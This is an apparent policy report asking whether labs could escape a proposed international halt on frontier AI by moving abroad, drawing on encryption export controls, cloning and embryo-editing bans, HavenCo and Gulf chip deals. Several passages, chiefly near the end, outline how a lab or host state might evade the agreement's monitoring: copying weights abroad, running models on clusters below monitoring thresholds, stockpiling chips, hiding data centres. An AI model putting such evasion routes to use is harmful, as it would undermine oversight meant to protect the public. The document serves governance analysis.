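In January 1999 RSA opened a subsidiary in Brisbane and hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two Australians who had already written a widely used encryption library. Their products could compete abroad without containing American code, and they fell under Australian export rules instead of American ones. Australia had controlled encryption exports since at least 1987, according to GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty*.

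Other companies built businesses by selling stronger encryption than the American rule allowed firms to export. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported American browsers. Four years later it had 250 employees and half of Europe's internet banking market, according to an American government advisory committee quoted by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold a program that gave 128-bit protection to people using 40-bit American browsers.

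Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in May 1999, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. A count of products is also weak evidence of how many people used them. In 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets and that customers could not easily tell how strong a product was.

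The controls do not explain all of this foreign development. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products, 546 of them (63%) from outside the United States. The foreign share was 41% in the 1997 count. The two surveys used different methods, and the 2016 survey found very few of the 1999 products still on sale. But if American controls had been the main reason to develop encryption abroad, the foreign share should have fallen after the controls ended.

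### Moving to Anguilla

A few programmers did relocate. Vince Cate, an American, moved in 1994 to Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean, and started an internet company. The following year he offered to house visiting programmers while they wrote encryption software, which his company would sell worldwide. Michael Froomkin, an American law professor, warned in *Re: Anguilla Cypherpunks Meeting* (1995) that an American citizen or green-card holder who did this would break American law, just as someone at home would. Cate replied that the seller would be an Anguillian corporation and that he did not see how American law could cover it.

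Cate eventually accepted that his citizenship was the problem, so he bought Mozambican citizenship for about $5,000 and renounced his US citizenship "to be free of US laws on cryptography" (*My citizenship renunciation made difficult*, 1998). *FC exile finds home as Caribbean Brit* (Hirschfeld, 2005) reports that the United States then refused him visas to visit his family or to accompany his wife to surgery. Gerald Yin of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC later escaped the US persons rule in the same way, but he had a large company to run. Cate gave up a great deal to write software that Canadians and Germans could already write legally.

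### Exporting a book

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet without his having to relocate. A federal grand jury investigated him for more than a year before prosecutors dropped the case.

Meanwhile MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book in type that a scanner could easily read. The export rules exempted printed code but not the same code on a disk, and the government never challenged the book. For a later version, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages and rebuilt the program. It took them over 1,000 hours, but they had to do it only once, because everyone else could copy the result.

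### HavenCo

In 2000 a group of entrepreneurs tried to sell a way to escape national laws (Grimmelmann 2012, *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*). Sean Hastings, who had run a company in Anguilla, and Ryan Lackey founded HavenCo on Sealand, a wartime gun platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate broadcaster, had declared the platform an independent principality in the 1960s. HavenCo planned to make it a data haven, a place with good computers and permissive laws where customers could store what other countries prohibited.

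The founders forecast revenue of up to $65 million by the third year. They got about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. The company that supplied their fibre-optic link went bankrupt, which left them with a satellite connection about as fast as a good home line. Storing data on Sealand cost roughly ten times as much as on land.

Better equipment might not have saved HavenCo, because few customers needed what it sold. A company that kept its records on Sealand still had offices and managers elsewhere, and a court could order the managers to hand the records over. Gambling sites needed local companies to take payments, and once they had those they usually rented local computers too. People with controversial opinions could publish them cheaply from the United States. Professional criminals could use stolen credit cards to rent servers.

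HavenCo also had no protection against Sealand's rulers, the Bates family. In 2002 the family rejected a customer who wanted to stream films without the studios' permission, because they feared that the United States would press Britain to act. That November they took over the company, and Lackey said they broke an agreement to pay its debts. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputed Lackey's account. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because Sealand had too little law, with no court that could hold its rulers to a contract.

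A relocated AI lab would need its host more than HavenCo's customers needed Sealand, and the host could seize far more from it. But a lab with enough money could train a model for two years without selling anything, so it might not need foreign customers at first, and the commercial ties that undid HavenCo would restrain it less.

### Code as speech

The courts also made information harder to restrict. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled less than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program or even his paper describing the method, though it later exempted the paper. He sued in 1995.

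In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999), a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The court reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code also makes a computer do something, but the court held that it was still protected. The court objected especially that the rules gave officials unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no review by a judge.

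The ruling never became settled law. The court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In 2002 a government lawyer said that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules (Bernstein 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*), and the case ended without a final decision on them. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. In comments published by LinuxSecurity, Peter Junger, who brought that case, called it the leading one.

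These cases would help an AI researcher who wanted to publish a training method, but they would help much less with model weights. The Bernstein court expressly did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, the machine-readable form that people rarely read, and weights are even harder for a person to read. A member government could also avoid some of the court's objections by setting precise criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal.

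### Allies go their own way

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through a committee called COCOM. In 1991, COCOM decided to allow exports of mass-market encryption software. Most members followed the decision, but the United States kept its stricter rules (Koops, 2005, *Crypto Law Survey*). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser group of 33 countries that included former enemies, later replaced COCOM.

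In December 1998 American negotiators persuaded the Wassenaar members to exempt mass-market encryption products with keys of up to 64 bits from export controls, which implied that they would control anything stronger. But each country decided for itself how to apply the agreement. Europeans were also learning about Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States and other English-speaking countries, and many suspected it was used for commercial spying. European policies had ranged from no controls in Denmark to strict ones in France, but these countries now all wanted protection from American interception. In June 2000 the European Union ended encryption controls among its members and close partners.

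The US government had already begun to relax its controls. It raised the limit to 56 bits in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128. A bill to relax the rules further passed five committees of the House of Representatives in 1999. That September the administration promised similar changes, which left the executive branch, rather than Congress, in control of the rules. From 14 January 2000 companies could export most retail products of any key length after a single review, and programmers could publish free source code if they notified the government. In July the administration matched the European changes. Some controls remained, including licences for strong encryption sold to certain foreign governments and military organisations, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

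### Why the controls failed

Diffie and Landau think the controls prevented widespread use of encryption for forty of their fifty years. Even in the 1990s, the controls kept weak keys in products that millions of people used. But they could not keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. An AI agreement has to stop determined actors too, because one determined lab could be enough to defeat it.

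Several causes worked together, and they would not all apply to AI:

- **Developers abroad:** Swiss researchers had designed a 128-bit cipher by 1991, and PGP used it. AI has capable foreign developers too, such as DeepSeek, but an agreement that included China would cover many of them.
- **No scarce physical input:** anyone with an ordinary computer could write, copy and run the software. Frontier training needs thousands of scarce chips.
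- **Business opposition:** companies were losing sales to foreign rivals and had growing support in Congress. AI companies could lobby just as hard, though with a weaker case if China had joined.
- **Allies who would not copy the rule:** European governments saw little benefit in helping Washington to read their messages. Members of an AI agreement would at least share the danger it was meant to prevent.

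The American rule probably could not have stopped determined users, because encryption required no physical input. Even if every ally had adopted the rule and every company had supported it, people could still have scanned the PGP book. But business opposition and foreign competition better explain why the government gave up when it did.

Research papers and algorithms are the parts of AI most like encryption. A useful training method might fit on a few pages, as Snuffle did, and no government could recall it after publication. The MIRI draft's ban on publishing restricted research would therefore have to prevent the first release.

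Model weights are larger but still easy to copy. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. It would fit on one portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in just over two hours. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so a thief could probably run the model on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft.

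Large-scale training differs from cryptography because someone who copies the instructions still needs the chips and electricity. But publishing better methods can weaken chip controls by letting the same chips do more.

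## Human cloning and embryo editing: bans with few defectors

The methods for cloning an animal or editing an embryo are public, and a good fertility clinic has much of the equipment. No treaty bans human cloning or embryo editing worldwide. Yet nobody has shown that a cloned child exists, and only one scientist is known to have produced babies from edited embryos. Members of an AI agreement would want to know why so few people have tried, and whether the same reasons would restrain AI researchers.

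### The law after Dolly

In February 1997 scientists near Edinburgh announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. They had replaced an egg's nucleus with the cell's and transferred the resulting embryo to a surrogate mother. The following month President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories not to attempt it. Congress never passed a ban, but California and several other states did. Japan banned human cloning in 2000, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison.

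Laurance, then health editor of The Independent, reported in 1998 that British officials thought their law already covered cloning. In November 2001 a court ruled that it did not, and Parliament passed a new ban within three weeks.

The Council of Europe, which then had 40 member states, produced the first binding treaty, the *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), which prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another. The parent convention also bars heritable changes to the genome, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998*. Both bind only the countries that ratify them. Britain did not sign. Denmark signed on the first day, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* lists no ratification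 date for it.

A worldwide treaty failed even though almost every government opposed cloning babies. France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted it to ban cloning embryos for research as well. Britain and several other countries would not accept that, and in 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone a decision.

The UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (*United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning*, 2005). China, France, Japan, Norway and South Korea were among the countries that voted against it. Britain said the declaration would make no difference to its stem-cell research, Progress Educational Trust reported. A treaty limited to cloned babies would probably have had a better chance of adoption. AI negotiators could make the same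 mistake if they delayed a ban on superintelligence, which most governments might accept, until everyone agreed on which related research to restrict.

The rules on embryo editing (changing an embryo's DNA) are just as uneven. Fortune (2025) reports that it is illegal or blocked by funding restrictions in 70 countries. In the United States, Congress adds about 100 words to each year's spending bill to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that involves edited embryos. This effectively makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Privately funded laboratories may still edit embryos that won't be implanted.

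### Those who said they had cloned people

Clonaid was the most publicised would-be defector. The Raelians, a religious movement whose members believe extraterrestrials created human life, founded it in 1997 and registered a company in the Bahamas. By Clonaid's account, the Bahamian government soon cancelled the registration. Clonaid then equipped a laboratory in a former school in West Virginia, but after an FDA visit in 2001 it agreed not to attempt human cloning in the United States.

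On 27 December 2002 Clonaid's head, the French chemist Brigitte Boisselier, announced in Florida that a cloned girl called Eve had been born the day before. She would not say where. A journalist who was arranging DNA tests gave up ten days later because he could not reach the family, and said the story might be a hoax. When a Florida lawyer asked a court to appoint a guardian for the child, Boisselier testified that Eve was in Israel, and the judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction. Clonaid later announced more births, but no independent scientist has tested any of the children.

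Severino Antinori, a fertility doctor in Rome, and Panayiotis Zavos, a reproductive scientist in Kentucky, announced in 2001 that they would clone babies for infertile couples. They planned to work in an unnamed Mediterranean country, and Antinori also talked of using a ship in international waters. The two soon fell out. In 2002 Antinori said that a woman in his programme was pregnant with a clone, and in 2009 he said that three cloned children were living in eastern Europe. He never produced evidence for either claim.

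Zavos announced in 2004 that he had transferred a cloned embryo to a woman, then reported that the pregnancy had failed. In 2009 he said he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women, apparently in the Middle East, again without a lasting pregnancy. As far as anyone can tell, none of the plans to work abroad produced a cloned child. Keeping the location secret protected the clinics from regulators but also made the claims impossible to check.

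### He Jiankui

The one confirmed defector, He Jiankui, worked in his home country, as a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, China. He edited embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that HIV needs to establish an infection. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent them from passing it on by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the children to risk for little benefit. His team recruited eight couples. Two of the women had three babies between them, the first two of them twins born in October 2018.

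China's regulations arguably prohibited He Jiankui's experiment but, like those in many countries, were vague. Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, reports that He considered foreign rules only when he thought about turning the work into a business. In August 2017 he asked an American consultant to find investors for a "genetic medical tourism" company, to be based in China or perhaps Thailand, where regulators might be friendlier. He dropped the investor meetings the following January.

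A publicist who worked for He listed about five dozen outsiders who knew or suspected what he was doing before the news broke. Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, advised against it and later told him to get proper ethical approval. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, objected when he learned of the pregnancy and asked not to hear any more. Michael Deem, who had supervised He's doctorate in Texas, attended a meeting where couples gave their consent. Williams reports in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* that a source told the news site STAT that Deem also regularly received data from the trial, which Deem denies.

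None of He Jiankui's confidants stopped the experiment. A reporter exposed it after finding He's own entry in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude et al., 2020) proposed an international body that people who knew of such experiments could turn to. The MIRI draft's protection for people who report violations is meant to solve the same problem. But several of the confidants thought that advising He privately was enough, and some were excited by the work. Fear of retaliation does not seem to have been the main reason they kept quiet.

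He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of his company. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one suspended. Prosecutors said the team had forged an ethics certificate, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Chemistry World adds that all three received lifetime bans from reproductive medicine. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

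He Jiankui tried to resume research after his release in 2022. Hong Kong gave him a visa in 2023 under a scheme to attract talent, then cancelled it, and Fortune (2023) reports that the city began asking applicants about criminal records. He now wants to edit embryos to prevent Alzheimer's disease and has named South Africa as a place for human trials, according to *Rogue Scientist Who Gene-Hacked Human Babies Gear Up for More Human Experiments* (Al-Sibai). News reports republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns against heritable editing, say he has no laboratory or academic post. He also says the Chinese government has taken his passport, which would prevent him from moving to South Africa even if it invited him.

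### Companies that look abroad

For several years after the scandal, few people seemed to want to take embryo editing into clinics. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who worked on it in Oregon, told Undark that he had seen no sign of such interest until several startups appeared in 2025.

Preventive, based in San Francisco, has raised $30 million. Its backers include Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and, according to The Independent, OpenAI's Sam Altman and his husband. A Wall Street Journal reporter told KQED that the company was exploring other jurisdictions for its research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal.

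Bootstrap Bio, which hopes eventually to offer parents more intelligent children, planned in 2025 to begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Jewish World Review. One of its founders has also talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán.

Cathy Tie chose to keep her embryo-editing work in the United States. Her first company in the field, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and its successor, Origin Genomics, promised to operate "exclusively in the United States". *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin was testing its methods on cells in New York in September. Tie hopes to get around the federal limits through state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to experimental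 treatments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Manhattan Genomics had also campaigned to change the spending-bill rule, and a company that thinks it can change the law at home has less reason to leave.

None of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

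Próspera already hosts gene-therapy trials on adults, whose altered genes should not pass to their children. Pharmaceutical Technology reported in December 2025 that Próspera advertises "flexible" regulation and has attracted two companies working on ageing. Minicircle set up a clinical site there in 2021 for an early-stage trial but kept its headquarters and another site in Austin, Texas. Unlimited Bio incorporated in the zone in 2024.

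A company can therefore use Próspera for one regulated step and keep everything else at home. An AI lab could do the same by placing only its illegal training runs abroad, although these would need far more equipment than a clinic does. Próspera is also an insecure host, because the Honduran congress repealed the law behind such zones in 2022 and the supreme court declared them unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera has stayed open while it seeks almost $11 billion from Honduras in arbitration.

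### Why there have been so few

Technical difficulty probably explains most of the failure to clone people. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and nobody cloned a monkey from a transplanted body cell until Chinese scientists did about 20 years later. Antinori and Zavos may have been unable to do what they announced.

Difficulty explains less about embryo editing. The Financial Times' *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026) quotes the Stanford law professor Henry Greely as saying that hundreds or thousands of scientists could have done He Jiankui's experiment "if they had the money and stupidity". Doing it safely is much harder. CRISPR may edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it cannot be sure what the rest contain. This uncertainty deters people who care about the child, but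 He went ahead anyway.

The medical market is also tiny, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened and implant a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which Undark cites, estimated that editing could help with fewer than a dozen American births a year. At $1 million a birth, that would bring in less than $12 million a year. Max Berry, co-founder of the biotech company Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting of investors and scientists that the real purpose of editing was enhancement, such as making children taller or cleverer. Investors who believe him can expect a far larger market, which may help explain why companies have started to look abroad while most scientific bodies still oppose the practice.

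Fear of losing professional standing deters scientists. One of He Jiankui's advisers warned him about the risk to his career, and according to a 2026 article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, most scientists who privately favour embryo editing are too timid to say so. The industry has reinforced the stigma. In 2025 three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide ban, and the Broad Institute, which licenses newer editing tools, forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes. But stigma deters only people who expect it, and He seems to have hoped for admiration, and he could point to a 2017 report by the US national academies which said that trials "might be permitted" under strict conditions.

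Public revulsion helps keep the laws in place, though it is weaker for editing than for cloning. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 called research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

### How much of this would restrain AI researchers

An AI agreement would not benefit from a small market, because the expected profits from frontier AI are enormous. Technical difficulty would help only while members controlled the chips, because thousands of people already know much of how to train a frontier model.

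Stigma would be weak at first, because many AI researchers think their work is legitimate and even admirable, and a treaty would not change their minds immediately. It might still matter more than it did for He Jiankui, who needed only a few collaborators, because a relocated lab would have to recruit a whole team. But Scher and colleagues estimate that 5,000 technical staff work at the top companies. Even if disapproval deterred 95 per cent of them, the remaining 250 would be more than four times the number needed to rebuild a lab in the middle case.

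Public revulsion would also be harder to arouse, because a banned training run is harder to picture than a cloned baby and looks much like the runs that produced the chatbots people use every day. An accident blamed on AI could change that, but an agreement meant to prevent such an accident has to be in place before one happens.

Bans on embryo editing and a halt to AI development also differ in how many breaches they can tolerate. He Jiankui's embryo editing put three children at risk, along with any descendants who inherit the changes, and China could tighten its law afterwards. MIRI and other supporters of an AI halt believe that one successful breach could endanger everyone.

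Scientists first reported editing human embryos in 2015, and there has been one known case of edited babies in the 11 years since. If 1,000 people could have made edited babies in that time, the rate is one breach per 11,000 person-years. At that rate, 5,000 AI researchers would produce a breach about every two years. This rough calculation assumes that one researcher could act alone, which is unrealistic while frontier training needs thousands of chips, but it also ignores the much larger rewards in AI. A halt on AI would therefore have to rely on chip controls for much of the restraint that low profits and stigma have provided in embryo editing.

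## Why a small, wealthy state might take in a lab

Próspera sells light regulation to foreign companies, but Honduras can try to close it. A sovereign state could offer a relocated AI lab more security. Tax havens are a natural starting point for asking which states might host one and why, because they have sold light regulation for about a century.

### The economics of tax havens

The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimates that multinational companies shifted about $1 trillion of profit to tax havens in 2022, roughly 35% of what they earned outside their home countries. Households held about $12 trillion of financial wealth offshore, around an eighth of the world's yearly output.

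Havens are usually small because a small country has little tax revenue to lose. Suppose a country taxes company profits at 25% and considers cutting the rate to 5% to attract foreign companies. If D is the profit its own companies make and F is the foreign profit it would attract, the cut raises revenue if

5% × (D + F) > 25% × D

This is true only when F is more than four times D. A country whose companies earn $1 billion would need to attract just over $4 billion, while one whose companies earn $1 trillion would need more than $4 trillion, about four times what all multinationals shift in a year. The small country also gains fees and jobs for its lawyers, accountants and bankers.

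Dainoff's *Outlaw Heaven* describes becoming a haven as a deliberate development strategy for places that lack natural resources and people but can write their own laws. Laffitte's *The market for tax havens* counts almost 50 havens, including Singapore and Switzerland, mostly on the edges of large markets.

But most small countries are not tax havens. Dharmapala and Hines (2009), in *Which countries become tax havens?*, looked at 209 countries and territories and found that about 15% were havens, which tended to be small, rich and well governed. A typical country with fewer than a million people has a 26% chance of being a haven if it is governed as well as Brazil, and a 61% chance if it is governed as well as Portugal. This may be because low taxes attract much more investment where investors trust the courts and officials, as their evidence from American firms suggests.

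Hosting an AI lab has some of the same appeal. A state with no frontier lab has no industry of its own to protect, and most of the harm from an accident would probably fall on other countries. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has about 11 million people, or 0.13% of the world's population. If an accident did the same damage to everyone, the UAE would bear about 0.13% of it but could keep all the income from hosting, though this reasoning fails if the accident kills everybody.

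Rent from chips alone would not persuade a rich state to host a lab. At $2 per chip-hour, 50,000 chips would bring in about $900 million a year, less than 0.2% of the UAE's economic output. A host would more likely want part-ownership of the lab or first use of its models.

### Scoring the candidates

A relocated lab needs electricity, chips, money, protection from the agreement's members, and a place where researchers are willing to live. The table scores four small or wealthy states on each of these from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). It also includes India, because the other four are so weak on protection. The scores are rough judgements based on the figures below. Adding them up would be misleading, because good living conditions cannot make up for a lack of chips.

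| State | Power | Chips | Money | Protection | Life for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Saudi Arabia | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Switzerland | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| India | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The UAE is building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. At full capacity it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state funds, manages $385 billion. The UAE also has some experience training large models, since an institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in 2023. Nearly nine in ten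 residents are foreigners, so researchers would find it easy to settle, although a war with Iran has made the country less attractive.

Saudi Arabia has similar strengths but has made less progress. Its sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company that plans 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. Saudi Arabia has fewer AI researchers than Singapore or Switzerland, which may make it less attractive to researchers elsewhere, since stem-cell scientists cared most about the collaborators at a new location.

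Singapore already attracts AI companies. The Executive Brief's *Singapore courts OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic*, which summarises Fortune's reporting, says that OpenAI committed 300 million Singapore dollars ($234 million) in 2026 and opened its first applied AI lab outside the United States there. The government is spending a billion Singapore dollars on AI research and infrastructure, and two of the city's universities are among the top 12 in the QS world ranking. However, electricity and land are scarce, and the government stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Many companies now build them across the strait in Malaysia. Singapore's trade is worth about three times its yearly output, so a quarrel with both the United States and China could badly damage its economy.

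Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. In 2025 Swiss public institutions used it to train Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Apertus took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the MIRI draft's limit. Zurich also has a leading technical university and one of Google's largest research offices. But Switzerland imports electricity in winter, and the Biden administration left it off a 2025 list of 18 partners that could buy American AI chips almost freely.

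The importance of a country's electricity supply depends on the lab's goal. Singapore and Switzerland each use about 6.5 gigawatts on average. A lab that had moved 100,000 chips abroad to escape a halt would need about 2% of that, which either country could supply. A lab trying to develop AI faster than a joint project might need gigawatts, which would rule out both countries.

India is the only one of the five with nuclear weapons, though it is neither small nor wealthy. It has also shown that it can withstand foreign pressure. The United States and others imposed sanctions after its nuclear tests in 1998 and lifted most of them within about three years. An Indian government programme had made about 38,000 AI chips available to researchers and companies by the end of 2025. India might be safer than any of the richer candidates for a lab that expected the agreement's members to use force.

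### The Gulf chip deals

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have gone furthest in trying to get large numbers of chips, and both depend on American suppliers. The main Emirati company is G42. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares four large deals.

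| Deal | Chips announced | Who owns the site | Who runs the AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | Not stated | G42 | Microsoft |
| Stargate UAE, first part of the Abu Dhabi campus | About 100,000 | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other American firms |
| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Not stated | Not disclosed | Amazon |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | 18,000 at first, hundreds of thousands within five years | Humain | Humain |

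Humain's deal with Nvidia would give a host government the most control, because a state company would own the buildings and chips and run the systems. Under the other three deals, American staff would do much of the work a relocated lab needed, and their employers could tell them to stop.

A preliminary agreement in 2025 would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's newest chips a year. Chavez reports that about 100,000 of these would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Each chip, a GB300, does roughly 2.5 times the work of an H100, so the full quota would add 1.25 million H100-equivalents a year, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

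The approvals so far are much smaller. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, equivalent to nearly 90,000 H100s. Each company's allowance is still more than the 50,000 chips in the middle case for rebuilding a frontier lab, but less than the 100,000 in the fast case.

Fewer chips have arrived than the announcements suggest. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the UAE, which is about 7,000 H100s. The Emirati ambassador to Washington confirmed in May 2026 that the country had received a first batch of advanced chips, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy expects 500 megawatts of the campus to start in 2026, but The Straits Times reports 200. In late October those 200 megawatts were still only expected, according to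 EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Saudi Arabia keeps adding to its plans. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 new megawatts are for an unnamed American customer.

Even the full plans are modest by American standards. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that this one site will have about 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028. The UAE would need its whole yearly quota for four years to match it.

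### What the United States asked for in return

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 under an agreement that the American and Emirati governments helped shape. G42 had to follow American export law and turn away Chinese customers, and it faced financial penalties and arbitration in London if it broke the terms. It also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, which Chavez describes as voluntary steps taken under political pressure.

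G42 then offered to let American officials see how it uses its chips. The embassy describes a pilot system that tracks each job on a cluster and checks in real time that only authorised customers are using it. The American official Jacob Helberg told Congress that the system was voluntary and unprecedented, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a favoured export-control group whose other members are NATO countries and other close allies. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* (2026) presents the change as a reward for the UAE's help in the Iran war. Saudi Arabia is not in the group (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026).

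The new rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies receive AI chips without a licence. Only approved entities may use the chips under this exemption. G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies or successfully reapplied. TNW relays a Bloomberg report that G42's executives have discussed selling a majority stake to American firms to keep their access.

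### Would these conditions stop a host?

The conditions make the UAE a poor refuge from any agreement that the United States joins. Washington could refuse to renew G42's approval, and the monitoring system might reveal an unauthorised training run in progress. If Americans owned most of G42, the Emirati government would have even less say over its chips. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and a US president could freeze much of the money already invested.

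If the United States stayed out of the agreement, the Gulf states could safely stay out too, but an American lab would then have little reason to move.

Once enough chips had arrived, though, a ruler who wanted only one successful training run might accept losing all later deliveries. The new rule sets no expiry date on the approval of government agencies, including the armed forces, so an Emirati ministry could build up its own stock of chips while relations were good. The agreement's members would therefore have to monitor government computers as well as G42's.

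The deals could also bring model weights within a host's reach. To run its models on chips in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI must put a copy of the weights there, at least in encrypted form. Microsoft has considered isolating chips and weights inside a more secure area of G42's data centres, according to Chavez. That would slow a thief, but it might not stop a government that controlled the building and had months to work on it. Members could reduce this danger by keeping the weights of the most capable models out of countries that had not joined.

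### Why a lab is harder to hide than a letterbox company

In 2008, US government auditors found 18,857 companies registered at one five-storey building in the Cayman Islands, almost none of which did any work there. A company can move profit to such an address by changing its accounts, and it can leave nearly as easily.

Some writers expect AI to follow the same pattern. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?* compares Singapore, Estonia, the UAE and El Salvador with the countries that register foreign ships under light rules, and notes that the share of the world's shipping capacity registered in America fell from half in the 1950s to about 0.6% today. This is a fair warning about startups that sell AI software, since their engineers and rented computers can be anywhere. The comparison fits frontier labs less well, because a shipowner can register a vessel in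 Panama without building a shipyard there, while a relocated lab would need a large data centre in its host state or in another country willing to ignore the agreement.

Large data centres are hard to hide. Abu Dhabi had not disclosed where Stargate UAE was, but in April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site was near the Al Dhafra air base. A government could put the chips underground, but foreign intelligence agencies could still look for the power lines and waste heat.

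Unlike a tax haven, a host would also depend on suppliers. The Cayman Islands can register as many companies as customers want, but no candidate host can make advanced AI chips. The UAE and Singapore have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains whose members also include Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Leaving that group to protect one lab would cut a host off from most of the companies that could supply replacement hardware.

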